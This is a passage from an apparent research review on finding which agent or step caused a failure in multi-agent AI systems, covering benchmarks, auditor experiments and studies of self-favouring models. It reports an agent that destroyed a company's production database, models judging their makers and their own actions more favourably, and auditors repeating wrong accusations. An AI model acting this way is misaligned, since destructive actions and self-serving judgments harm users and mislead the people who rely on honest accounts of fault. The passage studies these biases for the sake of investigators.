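CHIEF identified the right agent in about 77% of Who&When's runs. It identified the right step in 52.0% of the runs from automatically assembled systems, but in only 29.3% of those from hand-crafted systems, which are usually longer. The lower figure represents 17 of 58 runs, so a different result in a few of them would change it noticeably. CHIEF also draws on worked solutions from the two task collections that Who&When uses, and an investigator looking into a new kind of incident would have nothing comparable.

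An approach that needs less compute is to train a small model on labelled failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) represents a log as a chain of steps and a network of agents. The model processes what came before a step separately from what came after, because earlier events help show whether the step was wrong and later events show what damage followed. It builds a profile of each agent from that agent's steps, then uses the profile to reassess each step.

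ASCon correctly identified the agent at fault in 81.0% of cases and the step in 63.3% on TracerTraj, a collection of failures that *AgenTracer* labelled automatically by replaying runs and planting errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 54.3% and 32.7%. On Who&When, which ASCon had not trained on, ASCon's accuracy fell to 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps, below DeepSeek's 58.7% and 22.3%. But when DeepSeek was also given ASCon's predictions, its step accuracy on Who&When rose to 43.5%.

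*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler model. The model learns from pairs of log entries, one at fault and one not, and then scores each entry in a log based on the words and word fragments it contains. The highest-scoring entry determines both the step and the agent, whereas ASCon chooses them separately and so can name a step that its chosen agent never took. RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text logs in *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When.

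### Planted errors are easier to find

On TraceElephant's natural failures, RecordRoute found only 27.1% of steps, far below that 90.9%. The difference probably comes from how the labels are made. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's developers start from a run that succeeded, plant an error at one step, and keep the result only if the run now fails. This gives a tested label, which is an advantage over an expert's opinion, but planting the error may also leave traces.

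Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step on its own, so it can't check a claim against anything earlier in the log. Two systems in Who&When Pro record agents' reasoning. Using only that reasoning, the classifier found 100% of the planted errors in the first system and 95.2% in the second. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the full logs from the first system and found between 56% and 59%.

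The classifier may be picking up signs of planting, or the planted mistakes may be obvious from their own text. Xu and Gao can't separate these explanations, but one of Duan and colleagues' own checks points towards the first. After they masked the content words in the logs and removed the task descriptions, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the errors. It could hardly have been judging whether a step was true without seeing what the step was about.

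Xu and Gao also trained two language models on logs from the first system, where the agent's written reasoning happens to stop right after the planted error. These models scored almost 100%, largely because they had learned where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

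Methods can rank differently on natural failures than on planted ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier scored 65.7% on planted errors and GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, but on natural errors the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. The type of task may explain part of this reversal, because all the coding failures in the test were planted.

The table lists the highest scores from these methods. For incidents, the rows with natural failures are the better guide.

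| Dataset | Failures | Method | Agent | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | Natural | CHIEF, from Wang and colleagues | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, assembled systems | Natural | CHIEF, from Wang and colleagues | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Who&When, all | Natural | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon, from Jiang and colleagues | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Model that can rerun the system, from Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
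| TracerTraj | Replayed and planted | ASCon, from Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text logs | Planted | RecordRoute, from Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% |

On natural failures, the best methods now name the right agent about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, up from 53.5%, and the right step about 30% to 50% of the time, up from 14.2%. Many of the language models tested are small or date from 2025, so the strongest current ones may do better.

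### When several answers are defensible

A model can also score low because it gave a reasonable answer that differs from the label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how often experts agree. Three experienced AI engineers independently read 289 failed runs, marked every step that helped to cause the failure, and explained what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours in total.

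All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two of them marked another 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%. The experts disagree partly because they have different ideas of a correct run. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first will see an error where the team started writing code, while another will accept the code and look for the error later. The definition of a decisive error doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it requires the investigator to substitute "a correct action" without specifying which one.

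Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore has no single right answer. It ranks steps by how many experts marked them and compares that ranking with one from the model, which answers three times. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives the most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on runs from automatically assembled systems, where a random ranking scores 0.31. On the longer runs from hand-crafted systems, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining answers from three different models raised the best scores to 0.82 and 0.50.

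In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad at attribution by accepting only one answer. This is partly right, because a model that names the Checker in the database example has found a real fault but gets the same zero as one that names step 2. But a score of 0.44 on long runs leaves plenty of room for ordinary model mistakes. The experts make mistakes too, and MP-Bench treats a step that one expert marked carelessly the same as one that only the most perceptive expert noticed. When Chen and colleagues asked their experts for just one agent and one step, agreement was well above chance (0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some failures apparently do have one step that stands out.

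Single labels cause the most trouble when agents share a fault. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the answer had to be within a five-minute walk. The planning agent noted the limit at step 14, the web-browsing agent ignored it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. It is unclear whether the planner should have passed the limit on more firmly or the browser should have been more careful. Both may be true, and a developer would probably want to fix both. Planting errors hides this problem without solving it. If a checking agent lets a planted false claim through, the label records the claim but not the missed check.

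An alternative is to ask for every agent at fault, but this needs careful scoring. The Aegis benchmark does this, and its main score gives partial credit for incomplete answers. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2% on this measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they counted only exactly correct sets, GPT-4.1 did much better than blaming every agent, but scored only 20.7%.

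### Why people and companies are missing

These benchmarks accept only an agent or part of an agent system as the answer, so an operator who gave a vague or dangerous instruction would not appear in the results. Jiang and colleagues add the user to their network of agents so that the model can compare each step with the request, but they never treat the user as a possible culprit.

This follows from what the benchmarks are for. Chen and colleagues describe failure attribution as a task for developers who want to repair their own systems, and a developer needs to know which component to change. The tasks are also mostly fixed questions with known answers, so no human supervises the run or approves an action partway through. The definition of a decisive error depends on replacing a step in the log, so it can't cover a safeguard that nobody built.

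Poor coordination and poor system design, however, did as much harm as errors by individual models in a study of more than 1,600 agent logs, cited in the review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). TraceElephant shows the model how each system was designed, which improves the model's accuracy. But if the model concluded that the design gave no agent the job of checking something, it would still have to name one of the agents.

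An investigator could easily add the missing parties to the log. For the PocketOS deletion, they could insert Railway's decision to let its API delete without delay, then Crane's creation of the token, then the agent's session. The harder problem is that the rules for choosing among errors would then single out particular kinds of party. Railway's decision came first, and correcting it would have prevented the lasting disruption. If it counts as an error, the earliest-error rule would select Railway whatever Crane or the agent did afterwards. In general, that rule would tend to select developers and suppliers, because they act before anyone else. Chen and colleagues' rule would instead tend to select whoever last had the job of catching the mistake. In many deployed systems that is the human operator, so a rule designed for debugging software could turn that person into a moral crumple zone.

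## Finding the origin of a fault from the parties' own reports

Failure-attribution benchmarks give the model a single log that covers every agent. But after an incident involving several companies, an investigator may have only what each company chooses to report. For the PocketOS deletion, the public has one post from Crane and one from Railway, and each had an interest in how fault was assigned.

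### Why nobody holds the whole log

Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, describe a company whose agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees an authenticated request and its effect, but not what the employee asked for, what limits the company had set, or whether something the agent read along the way changed the task. The company can hand over its log, but the provider would then be relying on a record the company controls. Railway was in much the same position when it received a request with a valid token.

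The standard ways of connecting agents don't solve this. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) so that agents from different vendors could cooperate without sharing memory, tools or context (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). A year later, more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation points out that a company using A2A gets a description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. Schifter (2026) reports in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that at the data company Eon, A2A did not carry enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer.

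*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "broken attribution chain", in which every organisation logs its own agents but nobody can join the logs. It recommends shared identities for agents, a log that no participant can secretly alter, and a cryptographic signature from each company on its own part. A signature shows that the company stood by the record, but not that the recorded events happened. Outsiders usually get even less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which tend to omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

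### Six agents and one defect

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how well a model can find a fault from the parties' own reports. The experiment simulates a supply chain with six steps: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. One agent handles each step and files a report. Arslan put one defect into each of the 480 basic cases, at one of the first five steps, because no later agent could notice a defect at the sixth. The defect was either an inconsistency, such as a quantity that contradicts earlier figures, or the omission of a required record. Each of the five steps was the origin in 96 cases, and every case had a twin without the defect.

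The agents could see only what their own company's tools showed them, and none read another's report. An agent that noticed a problem reported the type of anomaly, the step where it suspected the fault began, and its evidence. An *auditor model* that had taken no part in the events then named the step at fault. It read either the six reports plus the documents that started the case, or the raw documentation from the whole chain.

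All six agents were GPT-4.1 Mini in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another. The main auditor was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

| Model running the chain | What the auditor read | Named the right step | Mutual information | Named a step that some agent suspected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reports | 26.0% | 0.065 bits | 95.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Documentation | 63.9% | 1.073 bits | 47.6% |
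| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reports | 63.2% | 0.809 bits | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Documentation | 63.3% | 1.057 bits | 65.3% |

An accuracy of 26% is barely better than that of a *constant accuser*, an auditor that always blames the same step. Each of the five steps is the origin equally often, so a constant accuser is right in 20% of cases.

Mutual information measures how much the auditor's answer Y reveals about the true origin X:

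$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A perfect auditor scores log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a constant accuser scores 0, because its answer is the same whatever happened. An auditor that always named the step after the true one would never be right but would still score 2.3 bits, because anyone who knew its habit could work out the origin. The measure therefore can't replace accuracy, but it does distinguish an auditor that is often wrong from one that hardly responds to the case. The auditor reading GPT-4.1 Mini's reports scored 0.065 bits, which puts it close to the second kind.

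Much of the problem came from the agents' own reports. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed step 1 in 95% of cases. Arslan checked whether it was choosing the step whose job matched the missing document, but it still blamed step 1 88% of the time when the document was a final release check. The steps Claude Haiku blamed matched the true origin much more closely, and so did the auditor's answers when it read Claude Haiku's reports.

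### When no agent suspects the right step

On Claude Haiku's chains, the usefulness of the reports depended on whether any agent had named the true origin. When at least one had, the auditor found the origin in 80.6% of cases from the reports and 69.1% from the documentation. When none had, it found the origin in 8.7% of cases from the reports and 69.4% from the documentation. The overall averages were nearly equal, at 63.2% for the reports and 63.3% for the documentation.

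GPT-4.1 Mini's chains show the same collapse. No agent named the true origin in 59.5% of the cases that Arslan divided up this way, and in those the auditor's accuracy was 4.1% from the reports and 60.3% from the documentation. Guessing at random among the five steps would have scored 20%. Always naming step 5 would have scored 31.0%, because the true origins in this group are no longer evenly spread. (GPT-4.1 Mini blamed step 1 so often that few faults from step 1 ended up in the group.)

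The 4.1% accuracy is less surprising given that the auditor chose one of the agents' suspects 94.4% of the time in this group. All those suspects were wrong by definition, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 5.6%. The comparison with the 60.3% is more informative, because the same auditor could usually work out the answer from the documentation. Poor reasoning therefore doesn't explain why it kept to the agents' list.

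### False alarms in clean cases

Arslan also gave the auditor clean cases, and told it in the prompt that there might be no defect and that it could answer "none". In 7,996 cases where every agent had stayed silent, the auditor never alleged a fault. But where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases on GPT-4.1 Mini's chains and 62.6% on Claude Haiku's. The second figure comes from only 281 cases, because Claude Haiku's agents rarely raised false alarms.

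On Claude Haiku's chains, the auditor asserted a defect more often after a false alarm (74.7%) than in cases with a real defect (40.4%). The comparison is a little unfair because every false-alarm case contains an alarm for the auditor to repeat, while some of the defective cases, which Arslan sampled at random, presumably don't.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. An earlier prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor accepted this false premise in 62.3% and 83.3% of the clean cases where every agent had been silent. An investigator who asks a model "which party caused this?" makes the same assumption that one of them did. The neutral prompt also raised the auditor's accuracy on GPT-4.1 Mini's defective cases from 26.0% to 38.2%.

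### Deleting one clause

Comparing reports with documentation can't show why the auditor failed, because the two differ in many ways. So Arslan deleted only the clause that gave the suspected origin from each report, and left the alarm, the anomaly type and the written evidence unchanged.

| Model running the chain | Did any agent suspect the true origin? | Cases | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
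| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 5,864 | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 3,988 | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 2,407 | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 6,439 | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

All four changes are statistically significant. The deletion helped when the suspicions were wrong and hurt when one of them was right. On GPT-4.1 Mini's chains, it cut the share of answers that matched a wrong suspicion from 94.4% to 3.4%.

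The written evidence might also have named the true origin, which would exaggerate the deletion's effect. Excluding such cases removed only four of GPT-4.1 Mini's 5,864 cases and left the gain at 41.2 points. It removed nearly a third of the cases from Claude Haiku's chains, and the gain fell to 20.1 points. Arslan also reran both versions in one shuffled batch, in case the model had changed between the original runs, and got almost the same results.

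The stated suspicion is only part of the problem. With it deleted, the auditor still reached only 45.2% accuracy on GPT-4.1 Mini's misattributed cases, compared with about 60% from the documentation. Faults from early steps were also hard to find with or without it. After the deletion, accuracy was 21.9% for faults from step 1 and 8.8% for step 2, rising to 73.5% for step 5. Early mistakes were also hard to locate in Magentic-One's full logs.

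### When the deletion is worth it

The net effect depends on how often the agents are wrong:

$$\Delta = P(\text{wrong})\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + P(\text{correct})\,\Delta_{\text{correct}}$$

For GPT-4.1 Mini's chains, the sample in the table contains 5,864 + 3,988 = 9,852 cases, so the suspicions were wrong in 5,864/9,852 = 59.5% of them:

$$\Delta = 0.595 \times 41.2 - 0.405 \times 14.7 \approx 18.6$$

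For Claude Haiku's chains, the share is 2,407/8,846 = 27.2%:

$$\Delta = 0.272 \times 26.7 - 0.728 \times 9.0 \approx 0.7$$

The deletion therefore raises accuracy by about 19 points in one case and hardly at all in the other. Arslan reports a smaller overall rise on GPT-4.1 Mini's chains, from 26.0% to 35.5%. Those figures must cover a different set of cases, because the two groups in the table average 31.0% before the deletion. They may include cases where no agent named a suspect, so there was nothing to delete.

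Setting Δ to zero gives the error rate above which the deletion helps, which is 14.7/(41.2 + 14.7) = 26% for GPT-4.1 Mini's chains and 25% for Claude Haiku's. So with this auditor and this supply chain, an investigator should hide the suspicions if more than about a quarter of them are wrong. An investigator of a single incident can't know that share, but a company that runs the same chain every day could estimate it by planting faults and checking whom its agents blame.

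### Stronger auditors and a second industry

Arslan repeated the deletion with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, using about 200 cases for each combination, and then with the original auditor in a software delivery chain. There, six vendors handled source intake, building, testing, code analysis, security scanning and release. These are the results where no agent had suspected the true origin:

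| Auditor and industry | Model running the chain | With the clause | Without it | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, supply chain | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% | 23.1 |
| GPT-5, supply chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, supply chain | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% | 39.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, supply chain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% | 30.5 |
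| Qwen3-30B, software delivery | GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.8% | 54.5% | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, software delivery | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.5% | 72.6% | 61.1 |

Wrong suspicions misled every auditor, though Claude Sonnet 5 resisted them fairly well on Claude Haiku's chains. With the clause removed, GPT-5 recovered less than Qwen3-30B on GPT-4.1 Mini's chains (28.1% against 45.2%), even though GPT-5 is much more capable.

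The loss from deleting a correct suspicion varied far more. With the two stronger auditors, it was 30.0 and 17.5 points on GPT-4.1 Mini's chains and too small to distinguish from zero on Claude Haiku's. If the 30-point loss is GPT-5's, as the order of the results suggests, deleting suspicions would help that auditor overall only when more than 56% of them are wrong. In software delivery, deleting a correct suspicion caused no significant loss on either chain, probably because the rest of the report contained enough to find the fault. The one-quarter threshold is therefore specific to the original set-up.

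### Shared responsibility and self-protection

Arslan originally set out to test for *diffusion of responsibility* in teams of AI agents. People are less likely to act when others could act instead, and *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) draws on studies of bystanders to propose a similar effect among AI agents. In a plan published before data collection, Arslan predicted that agents would flag fewer faults if told that flagging was a shared duty, and that the drop would be larger when the same six steps were split among more companies (one, three or six).

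It didn't grow. The estimated changes, +1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku, did not differ significantly from zero. Telling agents that they were individually responsible did make them better at distinguishing defective cases from clean ones, by 3.8 and 5.9 points, regardless of the number of companies. Arslan found this only in a later analysis, and for GPT-4.1 Mini it depended on the most emphatic of three wordings.

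The agents also seemed to protect their own companies. When six companies were involved, GPT-4.1 Mini named the true origin in 37.2% of cases where another company was at fault, but in only 6.1% where its own was. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

Position in the chain explains the difference. When each step belongs to a different company, the only agent whose own company is at fault is the one at the step where the defect enters. That agent finds the defect in its incoming material, so it blames someone earlier. To separate position from loyalty, Arslan looked at chains in which one company owned all six steps, so no agent had a rival to blame. Accuracy one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect was. At matching positions, accuracy was nearly the same with three companies as with one (for example, 97.6% and 97.7%).

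Arslan's agents had nothing to lose by admitting fault, so that result doesn't rule out self-protection in other settings. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares how people and agents divide credit and blame with a partner in a game of risk. People in the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for a success but accepted 30% of the blame for a failure, while agents in that position took about 43% of each.

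### Other judges that repeat what they are given

The auditor's behaviour resembles *anchoring*, the tendency of a judgment to move towards a value the judge has already seen. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts out of 5, sometimes showing them a low score attributed to an earlier judge. Seven of the models gave lower grades when they saw that score, by as much as 0.7 points. In a follow-up test, warning the models to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect.

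A record can mislead a judge by omission as well. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given the texts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, Gemini caught only one, and GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to nine. Here, warning that the record was unverified or incomplete did restore most of the lost catches for both models, but it also brought back false alarms. Labelling an agent's suspicion as unverified might therefore be a milder alternative to deleting it, although Arslan did not try this.

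Having the agents assess a fault independently also seems to help locate it. In *POIROT* (2026), the agents of a failed system each vote privately on where the fault lay, and the combined vote is usually more accurate than a single model's verdict. When the agents see one another's assessments first, they converge on one answer and accuracy falls.

### From the simulation to a real dispute

Both of Arslan's chains are synthetic, with one planted defect and six tidy reports per case. The agents ran on two small models, and the results depend heavily on how those models err. Most of GPT-4.1 Mini's wrong suspicions came from missing records, which it nearly always blamed on step 1. That habit doesn't account for the effect of the deletion, because the deletion helped even more with inconsistencies. Arslan screened seven other cheap models, and five flagged too few faults to be usable. One person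 checked a sample of the cases and judged that in half of the sampled omissions, it was debatable whether the missing record mattered.

Arslan devised the one-clause deletion after the planned study and labels it exploratory. The split between right and wrong suspicions is also exploratory. The tests with stronger auditors and the software chain are better evidence because Arslan set their rules before collecting the data.

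A larger difference is that companies in real incidents have money and reputation at stake. Their stated suspicions may be wrong more often than an agent's honest guess, which strengthens the case for hiding them from the auditor. But a company can also choose which observations to report, and hiding its conclusions would not correct for that. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that whoever runs the audit can withhold the conclusions. This is easy with a form that companies agree on in advance, but much harder with an account like Crane's, which blames the agent in its title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

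## Models judging themselves and the companies that made them

An auditor model can have a conflict of interest even if it never sees the companies' accusations. Anthropic built the model that deleted PocketOS's database, so an investigator who gives the case to Claude is asking it to judge the company that made it and a closely related model. The investigator may also suspect a particular party and press the model to agree.

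### Loyalty to the maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are lenient toward the companies that built them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly through the New York Times and the link-sharing site Hacker News, and presented them to 21 models, three from each company. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the main experiment.

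Each question followed one of 25 templates. Some asked for a summary, or whether the author was fair. Others came close to asking about fault, for example by asking whether the company could have done better and avoided the problem. A judge model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on content, language and completeness, with higher scores for answers more favorable to the company. The researchers averaged the three scores.

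Comparing raw averages would mislead, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are milder about everyone. The researchers therefore fitted this equation to the scores:

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

Here Y is the score, μ is the overall average and ε is random error. The four terms in between adjust for the model answering, the story, the judge and the template. χ is +1/2 if the story is about the model's own maker and −1/2 if it isn't, so θ_c, company c's *partiality*, measures how much more favourably its models judge their maker than the other terms predict. A partiality of 1 means entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else.

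Suppose a company's own models give stories about it an average score of 3.2 and other stories 3.0, while other companies' models give them 2.6 and 3.0. The stories about the company are evidently worse, since other companies' models score them 0.4 lower than the other stories, yet its own models score them 0.2 higher. The gap is 0.6 points out of a possible 4, which gives a partiality of 0.15, about the same as xAI's.

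| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Its three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | Grok 4.20: 0.183; Grok Build 0.1: 0.130; Grok 4.3: 0.130 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | V3.2: 0.133; R1: 0.065; V4 Pro: 0.048 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | Sonnet 4: 0.057; Sonnet 4.6: 0.047; Opus 4.7: 0.037 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | gpt-oss-120b: 0.047; GPT-4o: 0.032; GPT-5.5: 0.031 |
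| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | All between −0.003 and 0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | All between −0.026 and 0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | All between −0.025 and 0.000 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three, whose intervals are narrow enough to rule out a figure close to xAI's. Adjusting for stories that broke after a model's training data ended made almost no difference.

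Finke and Casper point out that the newest model from each of the four companies was that company's least partial. The trend is weak, since GPT-5.5 was only 0.001 less partial than GPT-4o and two of the Grok models tied.

Models can also favor their makers by doubting the evidence. In a keyword search of the transcripts, Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the only models that sometimes told the user, without being asked, which company had made them and to take that into account. Opus 4.7 once declined to advise on boycotting Anthropic because of "an obvious conflict of interest".

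The study doesn't show why some models are partial, but Finke and Casper offer three explanations, which could all be true at once. A company may deliberately train or instruct its models to protect its reputation. It may also make them partial by accident, for example by training them on employees' writing, which probably flatters the company. Or a model may become partial without either, if it can identify its maker and comes to treat the maker's reputation as useful to its own goals.

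Their evidence for the deliberate explanation is thin. They quote Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and asks it to be careful about reputational and legal harm to the company. But that request concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and Anthropic writes elsewhere in the document that it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests.

Partiality is also measured relative to other companies' models, so the estimate for Grok would be positive even if Grok judged xAI fairly and every rival's model judged it too harshly. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested, and two of Anthropic's models occasionally wrote that they suspected this.

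All these scores measure how favourable an answer is. Nobody asked the models to divide fault among several parties, so the claim that a biased model would give its maker a smaller share is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a model that calls a failure unavoidable, or a report unreliable, is already making an excuse. But the scores don't show how much smaller the share would be. Anthropic's 0.047 doesn't mean that Claude would take 4.7 points off Anthropic's share of the blame for PocketOS. The effect may also differ there because a log of commands is harder to spin than a newspaper story.

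Finke and Casper suggest that researchers and journalists use models from more than one company, but it may be hard to find a model whose owner has no stake in an incident. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* mentions that Cursor might soon become a subsidiary of SpaceX, which also owns Grok, so Grok's owner might have a stake in the PocketOS case too.

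### Favouring whichever model it is told it is

Some of this favouritism may come from what a model is told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model received a list of good and bad words and wrote one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, beside each word.

On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of its choices. Through the API, which programmers use, it did so in 51%, showing almost no preference. This is probably because the website version starts with a hidden instruction telling the model that it is ChatGPT, and the API version doesn't. When the researchers added a similar instruction to the API version, the preference returned (91%). When they instead told the model that it was Claude, it favoured GPT in only 0.4% of its choices.

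The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its choices when told that it was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when told that it was Gemini. It also affected safety ratings, which are closer to what an investigator would ask for. The researchers described a medical chatbot and asked how safe it was on a seven-point scale:

| What GPT-4o was told | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini |
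| --- | --- | --- |
| It is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| It is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

These shifts are small in absolute terms, and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured itself less consistently. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect in either model.

Lehr and colleagues also told models that they were Kingo, a made-up model built by a made-up company called Ramp AI. The models then preferred Ramp AI. No developer could have deliberately trained them to favor a company that doesn't exist, which makes it more plausible that some of the favoritism models show toward their makers is accidental.

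The two studies' results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are hard to reconcile, however. The model favoured Google over OpenAI in 85% of its word choices when told that it was Gemini, but Finke and Casper found no partiality in it (−0.009). Perhaps word associations reveal little about how a model discusses the news, or perhaps Gemini favours Google only when the prompt tells it that it is Gemini.

An investigator could try leaving the model's identity out of the prompt and replacing the companies' names with letters. This takes little effort, but it may not be enough if the model can identify its maker without being told, or if the incident is as recognisable as PocketOS.

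### Judging its own conduct

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models can rate an action more favourably when it appears to be their own.

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models do something similar. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures whose cause was deliberately unclear. In half, the fault could lie with an agent or with the user's instructions, and in the other half, with either of two agents. Each model judged every case twice, once in the role of the agent that had acted and once as an outside auditor. Each time, it had to choose whether the cause was that agent or something external.

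The table gives the number of cases out of 100 in each group:

| Model | User and agent: blamed the agent only as auditor | User and agent: blamed the agent in both roles | Two agents: blamed the agent only as auditor | Two agents: blamed the agent in both roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 94 | 23 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 72 | 23 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 83 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 51 | 29 | 32 |

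The opposite change, in which a model blamed the agent only when playing it, was much rarer (between 1 and 10 cases). Random inconsistency would have produced changes in both directions about equally, so the role seems to have affected the models' judgments.

Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models show less of this bias, citing GPT-5.1's 5 cases. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in almost every case involving a user, which left little room for its answer to change. When both parties were agents, it changed its answer in its own favor as often as GPT-5 did.

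The 94 cases suggest that an auditor may tend to blame the agent rather than the human who instructed it. But all six models tested blamed the agent more than half the time in both roles, so the cases themselves may have pointed to the agent, even though GPT-5.1 had instructions to leave the cause open.

These models only played the part of the agent, whereas agents in the game of risk from *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* judged outcomes they had helped to produce. Two partners each chose one of nine locations. A bolder choice brought a larger reward but a higher risk of capture by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each partner then divided the credit for a harvest, or the blame for a capture, between the two of them. The researchers compared 800 agents with 764 people who played the same game.

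People's share of the credit exceeded their share of the blame by 8.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 points for agents. Agents split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds, so much of the difference may come from a habit of choosing the middle of the scale rather than from greater fairness.

The agents that favoured themselves were mostly the bolder partners. Bolder agents and bolder people both claimed 66% of the credit for a harvest, but the agents accepted 57% of the blame for a capture, while the people accepted 62%. The bolder partner contributes more to the risk, so these agents were excusing themselves where they had contributed more to the harm.

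Every agent in the game ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers assigned each one an attitude to risk, so other models may behave differently. For instance, Arslan's supply-chain agents showed no sign of protecting their own companies after Arslan accounted for their position in the chain.

### Agents that accept false accusations

Besides excusing itself, an agent can misjudge its own conduct by taking the blame for something it didn't do. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent's work is correct but the agent is later blamed, through a message, file or other input, for a problem. In some tasks the agent has just completed and checked the work, and in others it takes over finished work along with the evidence supporting it.

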